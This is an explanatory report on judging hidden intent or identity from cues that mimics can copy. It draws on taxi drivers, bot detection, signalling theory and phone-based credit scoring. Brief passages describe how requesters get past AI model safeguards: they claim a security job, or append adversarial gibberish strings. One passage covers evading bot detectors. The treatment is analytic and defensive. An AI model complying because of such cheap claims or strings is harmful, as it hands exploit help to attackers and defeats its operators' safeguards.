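# Classifying intent and identity from cues that adversaries can cheaply imitate

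## What is being inferred, and from what

Many decisions about trust depend on qualities that nobody can see, such as honesty, loyalty and intention. A person deciding whether to trust a stranger therefore relies on observable cues such as clothes, an accent, the wording of a message or the age of an account. Software that makes these decisions does the same. Both are classifiers in the broad sense, since they sort cases into classes by their observable features. Both can be fooled, because once people learn which features count, those with something to hide can copy them, sometimes with almost no effort or expense.

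A taxi driver deciding whether to stop judges a passenger's intent by age, sex, dress and where the passenger is standing. In New York, a driver may meet as many as twenty-five new passengers in a working day and has a few seconds to judge each one. Almost all passengers want a ride, but a few want to rob the driver, and in Belfast, with its long history of sectarian killing, a few wanted to murder a driver of the other religion. In 1996, the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health estimated that a taxi driver's risk of being murdered at work was sixty times the average worker's. Robbers have learned to wait at well-lit corners, as experienced passengers do.

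Social platforms have to sort people from automated accounts. In March 2026 Reddit announced that it would make some accounts prove that a human runs them. TechSpot reported that unusually rapid posting or odd technical activity triggers this demand. Hutchinson reported in *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (2026) that X followed in October with a test for suspect profiles.

The problem is harder when someone asks an AI model to find the security holes in a piece of code. A security professional who wants to fix the holes and a criminal who wants to exploit them can make the same request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request that could serve either purpose. The company's automated monitors looked for suspicious activity and, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, sent high-risk traffic to a less capable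 model. A criminal can also add a sentence to the request claiming that he works in security.

Four terms apply to all three cases. The *hidden property* is what the classifier must infer because it cannot observe it: that the passenger is peaceful, that a human runs the account, that the requester is a defender. The *receiver* is the person or system that reads the evidence and decides. A *cue* is any observable feature from which the receiver infers the hidden property (the sociologist Diego Gambetta calls it a sign). A *signal* is a cue that someone displays on purpose to change what the receiver believes. Donath (2011), in *Signals, cues and meaning*, shows how a cue can become a signal. Wrinkled hands are usually just evidence of age, but they become a signal when someone holds them up at a ticket booth to get a senior discount.

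An *honest sender* has the hidden property and shows the cues that go with it. A *mimic* lacks the property but shows the same cues in order to pass for someone who has it. Hiding a bad cue is also mimicry, since a robber who covers a tattoo is displaying its absence. Some dishonest people are not mimics, such as robbers who make no effort to look like anything else. When the cues look right but doubt remains, the receiver can run a *check*, a further investigation that takes more time or effort, such as Reddit's demand for proof or a driver's questions through the window.

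Game theorists classify outcomes by how well the cue separates honest senders from mimics. In a *separating* outcome, the two groups show different things, so the receiver can tell them apart. In a *pooling* outcome, as *Signaling Games* (2007) defines it, every type of sender sends the same signal, and the receiver learns nothing. Most real cues are *semi-separating*, meaning some mimics show them, but not enough to make them worthless. The outcome depends mainly on whether honest senders can readily produce the cue and mimics cannot.

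### Identity, allegiance and intent

When people ask whether someone can be trusted, they often want to know who the person is, which side the person is on, or what the person intends to do. The literature does not always distinguish these questions. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) describes the hidden property in Gambetta's main cases as membership of a social category. The paper calls this an "identity", but in this report's terms it is closer to which side someone is on than to who they are.

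A Catholic driver in Belfast wanted to know whether a young man intended to attack him. He could not see intent, so he tried to work out whether the man was Protestant. He usually could not see that either, because young men in Northern Ireland look much alike whatever their religion, so he relied on cues of religion. Each step loses information. Very few Protestants meant him any harm, for example, and a Catholic passenger could still rob him.

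Reddit's check has an even narrower aim, which its chief executive, Steve Huffman, described as confirming that there is a person behind an account, "not who that person is". Knowing whether an account is run by a human doesn't establish its intent, because a human can run a scam by hand, and Reddit also planned labels for automated accounts that provide legitimate services.

OpenAI weighs identity verification and intended use as separate factors when deciding who gets access to its cyber models. This makes sense because a cue can be excellent evidence of identity but poor evidence of intent. A passport can establish someone's name, but even a verified employee of a security firm might not report a vulnerability he finds. Meanwhile, plenty of people with no employer to vouch for them are only trying to patch their own server. A system that scores "trust" as one quantity will miss the difference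 between identity and intent.

### The two trust problems

Gambetta and the economist Michael Bacharach argued in 2001 that trusting a stranger involves two problems. The primary problem is whether the stranger has the property that would make him trustworthy in this situation. The receiver cannot observe that property, so he relies on cues, which creates the secondary problem of judging whether a cue is genuine or the work of a mimic. For example, a smiling uncle may be kind, or he may be a wicked uncle who smiles to look kind.

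A story about the London merchant bank Hambros separates the two. The sociologist James Coleman took it from Joseph Wechsberg's 1966 book *The Merchant Bankers*. A prominent Norwegian shipowner telephones the bank's Norwegian manager. He says a yard in Amsterdam has just repaired one of his ships and will not release it unless he pays £200,000 within half an hour. The manager keeps him on the line and sends a telex telling the Amsterdam branch to pay. A young German trainee, astonished, asks how the manager can be sure he was talking to the shipowner, since a voice on the telephone is easy to imitate. He also asks how the manager knows that the shipowner can repay the £200,000.

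The trainee's question about the money is the primary problem, and the manager could answer it because he knew the shipowner personally and knew that the man had every reason to stay on good terms with the bank. The trainee's question about the voice is the secondary problem. Coleman reported it but did not pursue it, although the shipowner's excellent credit protects the bank only if the shipowner is the person on the telephone.

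A good record is a reason to trust someone only if the receiver can recognise him as the person who earned it, so reputation depends on cues of identity. A thief who takes over an old, respectable online account also takes over its real history. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, concedes that his detector does not address stolen accounts, and suggests looking for a sudden change in behaviour to detect them.

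A receiver can also misplace trust without any mimic, by looking for the wrong property or by tying the right property to the wrong cue. Some people in Northern Ireland believed that Catholics had eyes set closer together. The belief was false even though eye spacing is hard to fake, so being hard to fake does not by itself make a cue informative. Donath adds a milder case, in which a cue misleads although nobody intends to deceive. Some women wear their hair very short to signal that they are lesbian, while others just like the style. She therefore uses *honest* and *deceptive* for single instances of a signal, and *reliable* and *unreliable* for the signal in general. A wedding ring on a married person is honest, but the ring is an unreliable signal of marriage because single people sometimes wear one too.

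### Base rates and likelihood ratios

Two numbers determine how far a cue should move the receiver. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more common the cue is among honest senders than among dishonest people. The *base rate* is the share of people in the population who lack the hidden property. Writing *L* for the likelihood ratio and *b* for the base rate, the odds that a person who shows the cue is honest are

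*L* × (1 − *b*) / *b*.

The worked example below uses Katyal's data on 1,387 human and 1,045 automated accounts, labelled by hand, from an older Twitter collection. The first three columns of figures follow from the shares he reports. The last two apply the formula at the collection's base rate of 43% bots and at an invented rate of 90%, which a platform might face during a wave of fake sign-ups.

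| Cue | Humans showing it | Bots showing it | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an account with the cue is human, at 43% bots | Same chance, at 90% bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified badge | 46% | 1% | about 46 | 98% | 84% |
| Profile changed from the default | 78% | 40% | about 2 | 72% | 18% |
| Biography filled in | 86% | 89% | about 1 | 56% | 10% |

If the badge is a test for being human, a human who has one is a *true positive* and a bot that has one is a *false positive*. The likelihood ratio is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. (Papers on bot detection, including Katyal's, usually treat a bot as the "positive", so a false positive there is a human mistaken for a bot.) A filled-in biography is useless as evidence that an account is human, because bots fill theirs in slightly more often than people do. A changed profile helps a little when bots are a minority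 and hardly at all when most accounts are bots. Of a thousand accounts, 900 of them bots, about 78 humans and 360 bots would have one. Only the badge is strong evidence, and its likelihood ratio of 46 comes from a period when Twitter itself chose whom to verify. Platforms have since started selling badges, so the ratio will not stay that high for long.

The base rates that the formula requires are hard to obtain. Nearly half the humans in Katyal's collection had a badge, so the collection is clearly not representative of Twitter, and its 43% share of bots applies only to the collection itself.

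The same goes for requests to AI models. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 450 real security questions and classified 6.9% as harmful or offensive and 11.8% as defensive. These figures can't be used as base rates, because the researchers took fifty questions from each of nine topics, however common the topic was, and had already removed conversations flagged as toxic and prompts that opened with known phrases for bypassing a model's restrictions. They also classified requests by what the text asked for, and the text can't show how many of the people asking innocent-looking questions had bad intentions.

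### Why past data mislead

A machine-learning classifier estimates relationships like those in the table from past examples whose labels are known, then applies them to new cases. This works if the new cases behave like the old ones. Unlike a rain forecast, which has no effect on the weather, a rule about accounts changes how they behave. An operator who loses every bot that posts too many links will tell the next batch to post fewer. The training data record how people behaved under the old rule, or under none, so using them to set a new rule assumes that nobody will respond to it. *Strategic classification* is the branch of machine learning that drops this assumption and studies classifiers whose subjects change their features, through some effort or expense, to get a better decision.

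Katyal, drawing on a 2023 argument by Emilio Ferrara, explains why some cues were fragile from the start. Older bots wrote awkward, repetitive posts because their operators had only templates and weak paraphrasing software. A detector trained on those posts learned to recognise these tools rather than automation itself, and the awkwardness disappeared when better language models became cheap.

According to *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), random sampling tends to inflate the benchmark scores of bot detectors, which then often fail as bots take on new personas. The paper recommends testing detectors against harmless users who post as often as bots do. This test is harder, but those users are not trying to deceive the detector.

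### Imitation and adversarial perturbation

A hostile sender can beat a classifier in two ways. In *imitation*, the mimic shows the same cue as an honest sender. In *adversarial perturbation*, the attacker alters an input to exploit an error in the model, for instance by changing a few pixels in a picture, or by adding to a request a string of gibberish, found by trial and error, that makes the model comply. The gibberish resembles nothing that honest people write, and works only because of a quirk in the particular model.

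Biology draws a similar line between imitation and concealment. *Deception as Mimicry* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2023) defines mimicry as a partial copy whose function is to put the receiver in the same state as the original would. A harmless fly with a honeybee's stripes fits this definition. Disruptive coloration does not, because it copies nothing and only breaks up an animal's outline so that a predator fails to make out its shape.

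Katyal tested bot detectors against imitation and against something close to perturbation. He scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a random bot as more bot-like than a random human, so 0.5 is chance. In the first experiment, he rewrote the bots' tweets, cutting links, hashtags and mentions to human levels and tidying up the capitals and exclamation marks. This is imitation, because the new tweets do have as few links as a person's. The text-based detector's score fell from 0.842 to 0.785. In the second, he left the tweets alone and moved the detector's numerical inputs towards human values, whether or not any actual tweet could have produced them. The score fell to 0.466, slightly worse than chance. This is nearer to perturbation, although the target was still the human pattern. A second detector, which used only account history, held steady in both experiments. Neither attack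 changed account history, so this result is little evidence of how the detector would perform against an operator who buys old accounts.

The two attacks call for different defenses. A better reader helps against perturbation, because a person, or a model without the same quirk, will not misread the altered picture. A closer look may also be enough to catch a crude copy, such as the viper's tail that Artiga and Paternotte mention, which resembles a spider only roughly but well enough to fool a hurried bird. But some copies are exact. The sentence "I test security systems for a living" has the same characters whether a professional or a thief types it, so even the most careful reader cannot tell from the sentence which of them wrote it.

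## Deciding which cues a dishonest sender could not afford

Even when a copied cue is identical to the real one, the receiver can still ask what a mimic would have to risk or give up to produce it. A poisoner can say that the wine is safe as easily as an honest host can, but she won't drink a glass to prove it because she would poison herself.

Gambetta and Hamill, in *Streetwise* (2005), a study of how taxi drivers decide which strangers to pick up, take from game theory two conditions under which a cue separates honest senders from mimics completely:

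1. An honest sender gains more from acceptance than the cue costs him.
2. A mimic gains less from acceptance than the cue costs her.

Honest senders must have the resources to show the cue (the "can" condition), and mimics must lack them (the "cannot" condition). If the first condition fails, honest senders won't show the cue, and the receiver will turn them away. If the second fails, mimics will show it too.

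"Cost" here means the extra cost of showing the cue rather than not showing it. For a mimic, this is the *cost of faking*, which includes effort, money and the penalty she can expect if caught. People who meet face to face can usually show or say what is needed at almost no cost, so in practice separation depends mostly on the "cannot" condition, that faking the cue costs a mimic too much.

### A worked example

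Suppose that acceptance is worth 10 to everyone, honest or not, and that the receiver accepts anyone who shows the cue.

| Cue | Cost to honest sender | Cost to mimic | Honest sender's net gain | Mimic's net gain | Who shows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cue | 2 | 12 | 8 | −2 | Honest senders only |
| Same cue, after a new tool | 2 | 1 | 8 | 9 | Everyone |
| Cue that is expensive for all | 11 | 11 | −1 | −1 | Nobody |
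| Cue that is free for honest senders | 0 | 12 | 10 | −2 | Honest senders only |

The original cue separates honest senders from mimics because a mimic who faked it would end up 2 worse off than if she had not tried. Then someone sells a tool that lets her produce the cue for 1. Honest senders behave as before, but the receiver now learns nothing from the cue.

A cue is not trustworthy just because it is expensive for the person who shows it. In the table, the cue that costs honest senders the most, at 11, is useless because nobody will pay for it, while the cue that is free for them works perfectly. A website that makes every applicant fill in a forty-page form adds work for everyone, and may lose its real customers before it loses the fraudsters.

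The answer also depends on what is at stake. If a cue costs a mimic $12 to fake, she won't fake it to gain $10, but she will to gain $20, so a cue is "hard to fake" only relative to what a mimic would gain. If faking costs most mimics $12 but a skilled few only $6, those few will fake the cue even for $10, and the outcome will be semi-separating.

### Does honesty have to be expensive?

The mistaken assumption has a long history in biology. In the podcast interview *Diego Gambetta on Signaling Theory* (Social Science Bites, 2021), Gambetta traces signalling theory to two people working at roughly the same time. The economist Michael Spence asked in 1973 how an employer could tell which applicants would be productive. In his model, an employer can use a diploma to tell if able people find it easier to earn one, so that the job is worth the effort to them and not to others. The biologist Amotz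 Zahavi asked in 1975 why peacocks have such enormous tails, which attract predators as well as mates. He proposed the *handicap principle*, which holds that a signal has to handicap its sender to be reliable, so a peacock that survives with a huge tail must be fit.

Many biologists doubted Zahavi's handicap principle until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that he believed vindicated it. The principle then spread through textbooks and into anthropology and psychology, where researchers used it to explain religious rituals, risk-taking and generosity.

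Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that Grafen misread his own model. In the model, the same increase in display harms a weak male more than a strong one, so each male grows the display that suits his condition, and strong males grow bigger ones. These displays involve no waste, whereas Zahavi had held that waste made signals honest. Penn and Számadó think the model instead supports Zahavi's 1977 proposal that males adjust their displays to what they can bear. The reasoning is also close to Spence's about diplomas, and Spence never claimed that a signal had to be a handicap.

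Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, put the point in general form. They consider a sender of quality *q* who can ask the receiver for any amount *z* of some resource, and who gets a benefit *B*(*z*) from it. The receiver is willing to give a sender of that quality the amount *ẑ*. Honesty is stable if the sender's benefit is combined with a term of the form

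*T*(*q*, *z*) = *D*(*q*) − *B*′(*ẑ*)(*z* − *ẑ*) − (½*B*″(*ẑ*) + *ε*)(*z* − *ẑ*)² + …

where *B*′ and *B*″ are the first and second derivatives of the benefit and *ε* is a positive number. The parts that contain (*z* − *ẑ*) vanish for a sender who asks for exactly the right amount. For a sender who asks for slightly more, they cancel the extra benefit and leave him with a small loss. The remaining part, *D*(*q*), is what signalling costs an honest sender. He pays it whatever he asks for, so it has no effect on which request is best for him. It can be large, zero or even negative, in which case he enjoys signalling for its own sake.

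Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, tested this on 196 students in Budapest. A computer secretly assigned "high quality" or "low quality" to each sender, who then chose one of two meaningless symbols to show to a receiver. Senders of either quality gained 1,200 forints if the receiver gave them a resource. The receiver earned 1,200 forints by giving it to a high-quality sender or refusing a low-quality one.

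In the crucial condition, choosing one symbol over the other cost low-quality senders an extra 1,500 forints and high-quality senders an extra 200, nearly the same ratio as for the original cue in the table. The experimenters separately varied whether high-quality senders paid 100 forints for that symbol, got it free, or received 100 forints for using it.

The difference in cost between the two types of sender mattered a great deal. Senders chose the symbol that matched their type 71% of the time when the extra cost was higher for low-quality senders, 56% when it was 1,500 for everyone and 49% when the two symbols cost the same. It made almost no difference whether high-quality senders paid for the symbol (60%), got it free (57%) or were rewarded for using it (59%). The students were still a long way from the complete separation that the theory predicts. Even in the best condition, receivers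 made the right decision only 58% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. People may need more than twenty rounds of practice to read a cue properly, even if it should work in theory.

Costly signalling still has defenders, and some of their claims are compatible with the criticism. Marsili (2025), in *How online misinformation works*, counts the penalties that liars suffer afterwards as "costs". For example, some sparrows have dark badges that indicate fighting ability, and other birds harass a sparrow whose badge turns out to be misleading. Honest sparrows don't face this penalty. Penn and Számadó accept that punishment can keep signals honest but deny that this makes the badge a handicap, so this part of the dispute is mostly about terminology.

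There is also a case in which honest senders really do have to pay. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, examine a game in which a young animal signals to its parent for food. Needy and healthy young pay the same cost *c* to signal, but food is worth *a* to the needy and only *b* to the healthy. The parent loses *d* by giving up the food, and because the two are related, the young animal counts a fraction *k* of that loss as its own. Only the needy will signal if

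*a* ≥ *c* + *kd* ≥ *b*.

When *b* is greater than *kd*, the signal must cost at least *b* − *kd*, or healthy young will beg too. Similarly, if acceptance in the worked example is worth 15 to honest senders and 10 to mimics, a cue that costs everyone 11 separates them, but only because it costs mimics more than they would gain. Honest senders still bear the cost of 11 every time, which is reasonable where the receiver has no way to make the cue cost mimics more than anyone else.

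Kane and Zollman also doubt that such signals are common. They simulated evolution in 1,000 random versions of the game, with 1,000 starting populations in each. In almost half of the versions, fully honest signalling evolved from only a tiny share of starting points. Partly honest signalling, with a less burdensome signal that some healthy young also used, evolved much more readily, even when a more burdensome signal was available. Their model is about natural selection in families, so it can't be used to predict how many people will fake a cue on a website. But it suggests that a receiver should not expect a cue to separate people perfectly just because that outcome is possible.

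The best cues are as hard as possible for mimics to produce and as easy as possible for honest people. Cues that are hard for both should be a last resort.

### What keeps the cost of faking high

Two cues may be equally hard to fake today, but one may become easy to fake much sooner than the other because they are hard to fake for different reasons. The table sorts cues by those reasons.

| Protection | Cue that a person reads | Cue that software reads | What would make it cheap |
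|---|---|---|---|
| Physical constraint | Lifting a 200-pound weight, as evidence of strength | A reply within a thousandth of a second, as evidence that the sender is nearby | A hollow weight; a rented computer near the receiver |
| Skill or history that takes time to acquire | A local accent | Ten years of posts on an account | Voice-changing software; a market in old accounts |
| Penalty for lying | A police siren on a car | Answers on an online insurance form, where a lie voids the policy | Anonymity, or nobody checking |
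| Dependence on other people's acts | A reference from a former employer | Links to a website from established sites | Friends who will lie; sites that sell links |
| Individual distinctiveness | A client's voice on the telephone | A fingerprint | Voice-cloning software; a cast of the finger |
| Convention alone | Cycling clothes, as evidence of being a serious cyclist | A program's own statement that it is an ordinary web browser | It is cheap already |

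Even physical constraints can fail to keep a cue honest, because people are always finding ways around them. They look like the safest protection, since no amount of money will let a weak person lift a heavy weight. Donath's draft *Notes on signaling theory* (2005) borrows an example from the biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper. A big tiger can easily show its size by scratching a tree higher than a small tiger can reach. The biologists joked that the cue would fail if small tigers learned to stand on boxes.

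The fast reply in the table has the same weakness. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if a server sends an unpredictable question and gets the right answer within that time, whatever answered is at most 150 kilometres away. But a mimic on another continent can rent a computer in the right city and have it answer for her. The fast reply is still perfect evidence of where the computer is, but it never showed where the sender was, even when the two were usually in the same place.

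Skill and history are hard to fake because they take time, but they become easy to fake when a mimic can use somebody else's time. Donath's example is the winter tan, which showed that someone had the money and leisure for a holiday somewhere hot until tanning parlours let people with much less of either get the same tan near home. Similarly, a market in old accounts lets a buyer acquire ten years of online history that someone else built up.

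How well a penalty deters lying depends on the chance of getting caught as well as on the punishment. If acceptance is worth 10 and the penalty is 100, a mimic who cares only about the average result will lie if she expects to be caught less than one time in ten. Most drivers could fit a siren to get through a traffic jam, but few think it worth the risk. On the internet, it may be impossible to find the person who lied. Marsili points out that speakers can also reduce the penalty by leaving themselves a way to deny what they meant. Someone who reposts a false story can spread it nearly as well as its author, then say it was only a repost.

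A cue that **depends on other people's acts** forces a mimic to persuade, deceive or pay them. How hard this is depends on who they are. A former employer with a good reputation would risk it by recommending a thief, and so is harder to recruit than a thousand followers who risk nothing. The mimic may even have created all the followers, and then needs no one else's help.

**Individual distinctiveness** works even when every copy is flawless. African cuckoos lay their eggs in the nests of fork-tailed drongos, which will raise the cuckoo chick if they don't notice the foreign egg. *When perfection isn't enough* (2023) describes mimicry so good that cuckoo and drongo eggs need not differ in any consistent way. But eggs also vary from one drongo female to another, so a cuckoo egg that looks exactly like a drongo egg may not match the others in the nest.

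If each female in a host species lays one of twenty equally common egg patterns, a cuckoo that copies one pattern and lays in a random nest will match the owner's eggs one time in twenty, however good the copy is. *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes* (2021) adds that each female's eggs should resemble one another as closely as possible. If her eggs vary a lot, she will sometimes throw out her own when she rejects odd ones.

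The defence relies on the cuckoo being unable to choose an egg that matches the nest. A human forger can match a particular signature, because she can get a sample and practise. The receiver also needs to know what the original looks like. A drongo can see its own eggs, and a bank has a signature on file, but a taxi driver meeting a stranger has nothing to compare him with.

**Convention** offers no protection against someone who wants to lie, but conventional cues are still useful when nobody does, which is often the case. Economists call messages that cost nothing to send *cheap talk*, and Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in a well-known model that it can carry information as long as the sender and the receiver want similar things. A customer, for example, has no reason to lie to a barber about the haircut he wants. Similarly, a program's claim to be an ordinary browser may be reliable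 until websites start blocking programs that don't make that claim, which gives other programs a reason to make it falsely.

### Which cues taxi drivers trusted

Gambetta and Hamill wanted to know whether taxi drivers, whose lives depend on judging strangers, follow this logic without having studied it. They predicted that drivers would ignore cues any robber could produce, such as a smile, a cross necklace or a T-shirt with a peace slogan. They expected drivers to rely instead on cues such as a familiar face, a physical disability or the kind of place the passenger was leaving.

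Hamill spent twenty weeks in Belfast in 2001. The researchers interviewed 45 drivers and dispatchers there, sat in dispatch offices and rode along on shifts. When posters and leaflets failed to attract any volunteers, they telephoned for taxis and explained themselves during the ride. They also interviewed passengers, including ten people who had run off without paying and three robbers who had posed as good customers. In New York they interviewed 63 drivers, but these interviews were thinner because many of the drivers spoke little English and some suspected a government investigation. The researchers supplemented the New York interviews with newspaper reports of 128 murders and violent attacks on drivers, but they never managed to interview the most dangerous mimics.

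According to Möllering's (2006) review of the book, drivers preferred older passengers to younger ones, women to men, white passengers to black ones, lone passengers to groups, and wealthier people to poorer ones. They also preferred passengers they knew to strangers, and people who telephoned to people who hailed them in the street. Drivers in Belfast preferred passengers of their own religion, and Spanish-speaking drivers in New York preferred Spanish-speaking passengers. Drivers liked passengers who were calm, friendly, candid and absorbed in their own affairs, and disliked those who were agitated, shifty or inquisitive.

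Several of these fit the theory well. A woman of sixty shows her age and sex without trying, while a man of twenty would find them very hard to fake, so this is the free cue from the worked example. A face the driver knows is hard to imitate because it is distinctive. Möllering reports that Gambetta and Hamill concluded that drivers did put more trust in cues that were harder to fake.

Friendliness is on the list even though a robber can be friendly too, probably because an easily faked cue can still be informative when it is missing. Nearly all genuine passengers are civil, so a driver learns little from a polite one but has some reason to worry about a rude one. A similar explanation may account for the stranger finding that Belfast drivers were suspicious of sober passengers on a Saturday night. Most people leaving the pubs at that hour were drunk, whereas a man planning an attack would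 presumably want a clear head.

Drivers prefer people who telephone, but the value of this cue depends on circumstances. A caller has usually given an address, and perhaps a number, which makes him easier to trace only if the details lead back to him. In December 2000, during a feud between Protestant paramilitary groups, killers used a bogus call to lure Trevor Kell, a Belfast driver, and shot him dead.

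The interviews show that drivers can give reasons for their choices and that the reasons often concern what a robber could fake, but not that the choices were right. Gambetta and Hamill say that interviews can't provide a proper test of their hypotheses. They considered showing drivers photographs of passengers, or having them play a game for money, but decided that neither would capture what a driver does on the street. A driver who refuses someone also never finds out whether that person was dangerous, so a false belief about whom to avoid can last for years.

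Möllering objects that signalling theory doesn't explain how drivers bring themselves to trust anyone, which he thinks is the interesting question. Drivers often said that they went by gut feeling, and their cues never removed all doubt. He also criticizes the book for overlooking James Henslin, a sociologist who drove a cab in St. Louis in the 1960s and found that drivers there judged passengers by sex, age, ethnicity, neighbourhood and sobriety. Henslin's list makes the book's similar list more believable, because he worked in another city and with another theory, but it doesn't help to decide whether drivers use those cues because they are hard to fake.

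### Combining cues

The Times Literary Supplement's *Entry Points*, another review of the book, reports that drivers usually needed at least two or three bad signs to refuse a fare. This makes sense, because they lose money whenever they drive past a genuine passenger. Relying on combinations of cues also badly harmed some genuine passengers. Gambetta told Social Science Bites that in New York even Black drivers would not pick up young Black people, many of whom only wanted a ride home. Drivers also could not simply add up the good and bad signs. They generally preferred women to men, yet Möllering notes that teenage girls were among the passengers New York drivers dreaded most.

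Good signs can also reinforce one another, because, as Gambetta and Hamill reason, faking costs more as the number of cues grows. Suppose again that acceptance is worth 10, and that there are three cues, each of which costs a mimic 4 and an honest sender nothing. A mimic still gains if she has to fake only one cue, or two for 8, but faking all three would cost her 12, more than acceptance is worth. A receiver can therefore keep her out by requiring all three cues, even though each is useless alone.

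This works only if the mimic has to obtain each cue separately. A Protestant gunman posing as a Catholic in Belfast could learn the names of the Catholic pubs in an evening, but that wouldn't make the driver recognize his face. Online, a single purchase often supplies every cue. A scammer who uses a language model to correct his English can also have it add professional jargon, a polite tone and a plausible story with no extra effort. If one tool supplies all three cues for 4, the mimic again makes a profit of 6.

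The same problem appears in the likelihood ratios. Suppose that 80% of honest senders and 20% of dishonest senders show each of three cues, so each cue has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the cues are independent within each group, about 51% of honest senders will show all three, against 0.8% of dishonest senders, and the combined ratio is 64. Now suppose that every dishonest sender who shows any of the cues uses the same tool, which produces all three. Then 20% of dishonest senders will show the full set, and the ratio falls to about 2.6. That is lower than the ratio for a single cue, because requiring all three still rejects nearly half of the honest senders but no longer stops anyone who has the tool.

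The same arithmetic applies to birds' eggs. *Hosts of avian brood parasites have evolved egg signatures* (2015) explains that an egg signature can combine colour, brightness and several features of the pattern. Four colours and five patterns make twenty different signatures if any colour can occur with any pattern. If each pattern occurs in only one colour, there are five signatures, and a cuckoo egg that matches the pattern also matches the colour.

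To judge how strong a cluster of cues is, a designer should count the separate things a mimic would have to buy, learn or steal. A thief may need only one password to take over an account with a ten-year history, three hundred friends and a verified badge, so those three cues may amount to only one test.

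## Measuring the cost of faking each cue and weighting cues by it

A designer may know which cues a mimic has to obtain separately without knowing what each costs to fake. Most designers guess, dropping the cues that look easy to fake and treating the rest as impossible to fake, although people can fake most cues at some cost. It is more reliable to pay people to change a cue and measure how far they change it.

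In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured the cost of faking each cue, and weighted cues by it, with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. They were interested in digital credit, in which a lender's software decides whether to lend to someone by analysing their phone use. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time, and borrowers were learning which habits raised their credit limits.

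Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that made small payments instead. It recorded more than a thousand features of phone use, such as how many texts a participant sent and how long his calls lasted. The experiment had three kinds of week:

- In a *control* week, the participant received a fixed payment however he used his phone, so the app recorded his normal behaviour.
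- In a *simple* week, the app paid him for one randomly chosen behaviour at a random rate, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every call he received. Sometimes the rate was negative, and he lost money each time.
- In a *complex* week, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it guessed from his phone use that he was, for example, a high earner. Some participants saw only this offer. Others also saw the exact formula and a calculator for trying out different behaviour.

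The researchers used data from the control and simple weeks, which came first, to estimate costs, then tested rules based on those estimates in the complex weeks. They chose each participant's target at random from a list that included high income, intelligence and being married, so each participant had a reason to look like that kind of person whether or not he was one.

Random rates matter because people text a lot for many reasons. A researcher who only watched a real lender's customers couldn't tell someone who texts a lot to get a loan from someone who texts a lot because they have many friends.

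### What it costs to change a habit

The researchers assumed that the cost of changing a behaviour grows with the square of the change. If someone normally does something *x*₀ times a week and does it *x* times instead, the change costs him

½*c*(*x* − *x*₀)²,

where *c* is a number that the experiment has to find. A few extra texts are hardly any trouble, but the two-hundredth is a nuisance. If the app pays him *β* for each one, he will keep adding texts until the next one would cost him as much as it earns, which happens when

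*x* − *x*₀ = *β* / *c*.

So *c* is roughly the rate of pay divided by the average change in behaviour. The table gives estimates of *c*, in cents per squared action, from the August 2026 appendix to Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026). The last column applies the formula to a payment of one cent per action.

| Behaviour | Estimated *c* | Extra actions per week for one cent each |
|---|---|---|
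| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Each different person who sends a text | 6.04 | 0.17 |
| Each different person who calls in working hours | 6.67 | 0.15 |

Ten extra texts would cost a typical participant less than 2 cents' worth of trouble, and ten extra calls about 24 cents' worth.

The experiment supports the previous section's suggestion that a cue is harder to fake if it depends on what other people do, but only for calls. Receiving a call cost more than twice as much as making one, while receiving a text cost hardly more than sending one, presumably because friends will text back if asked. When the app paid people for missed incoming calls, they also sent more texts, and the researchers suspect that they were asking their contacts to ring. Depending on other people therefore makes a cue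 harder to fake only if those people are reluctant to help. Counting the people who send texts works much better than counting the texts, because a friend who sends fifty texts still counts as one sender.

Complicated behaviour was also harder to change than simple behaviour. Day-to-day variation in someone's texting had a *c* of about 92. This figure isn't directly comparable with those in the table because the units differ, but people seem to find it easier to send more texts than to send them more irregularly.

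Some of the estimates, including the one for average call length, run into the millions. These shouldn't be taken literally, because the payments produced little or no measurable change in those behaviours and the researchers' method deliberately treats weak evidence of a response as no response. The estimates for easier behaviours are also rough. In a direct comparison, each cent paid per text raised the number of texts by about 24.5, with a standard error of 16. The evidence that people responded to the payments at all is much stronger (*p* < 0.001 for all the behaviours together).

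People also differed in how easily they changed their habits. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found it about 9% easier. When the researchers included differences they couldn't explain, someone at the 90th percentile of ease found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

### Raising the bar

Once a designer knows the cost of faking a cue, the simplest way to use that knowledge is to require more of the cue. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that learns that children from homes with many books do well. If the school starts admitting children based on the number of books at home, parents can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

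People respond to rules in this way. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an early draft of the Kenya paper, mentions a census that added a question about flat-screen televisions. In a follow-up survey, people under-reported owning one by 16%, apparently to look poorer.

Hardt and colleagues treat classification as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player commits to a strategy before the other responds. The receiver publishes a rule, and each subject then decides whether to change his features, at a cost, to get a better decision. The receiver wants the decision to be right for the subject's original features.

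Suppose a place at the school is worth $200 to every family and a book costs $2. A family will buy up to 99 books to get in, since buying 100 would use up the gain. The school wants the families who would own at least 151 books anyway. If it sets the bar at 151, every family with 52 or more will buy its way in. If it sets the bar at 250, only families with at least 151 will find it worthwhile to make up the difference, and these are the families it wants.

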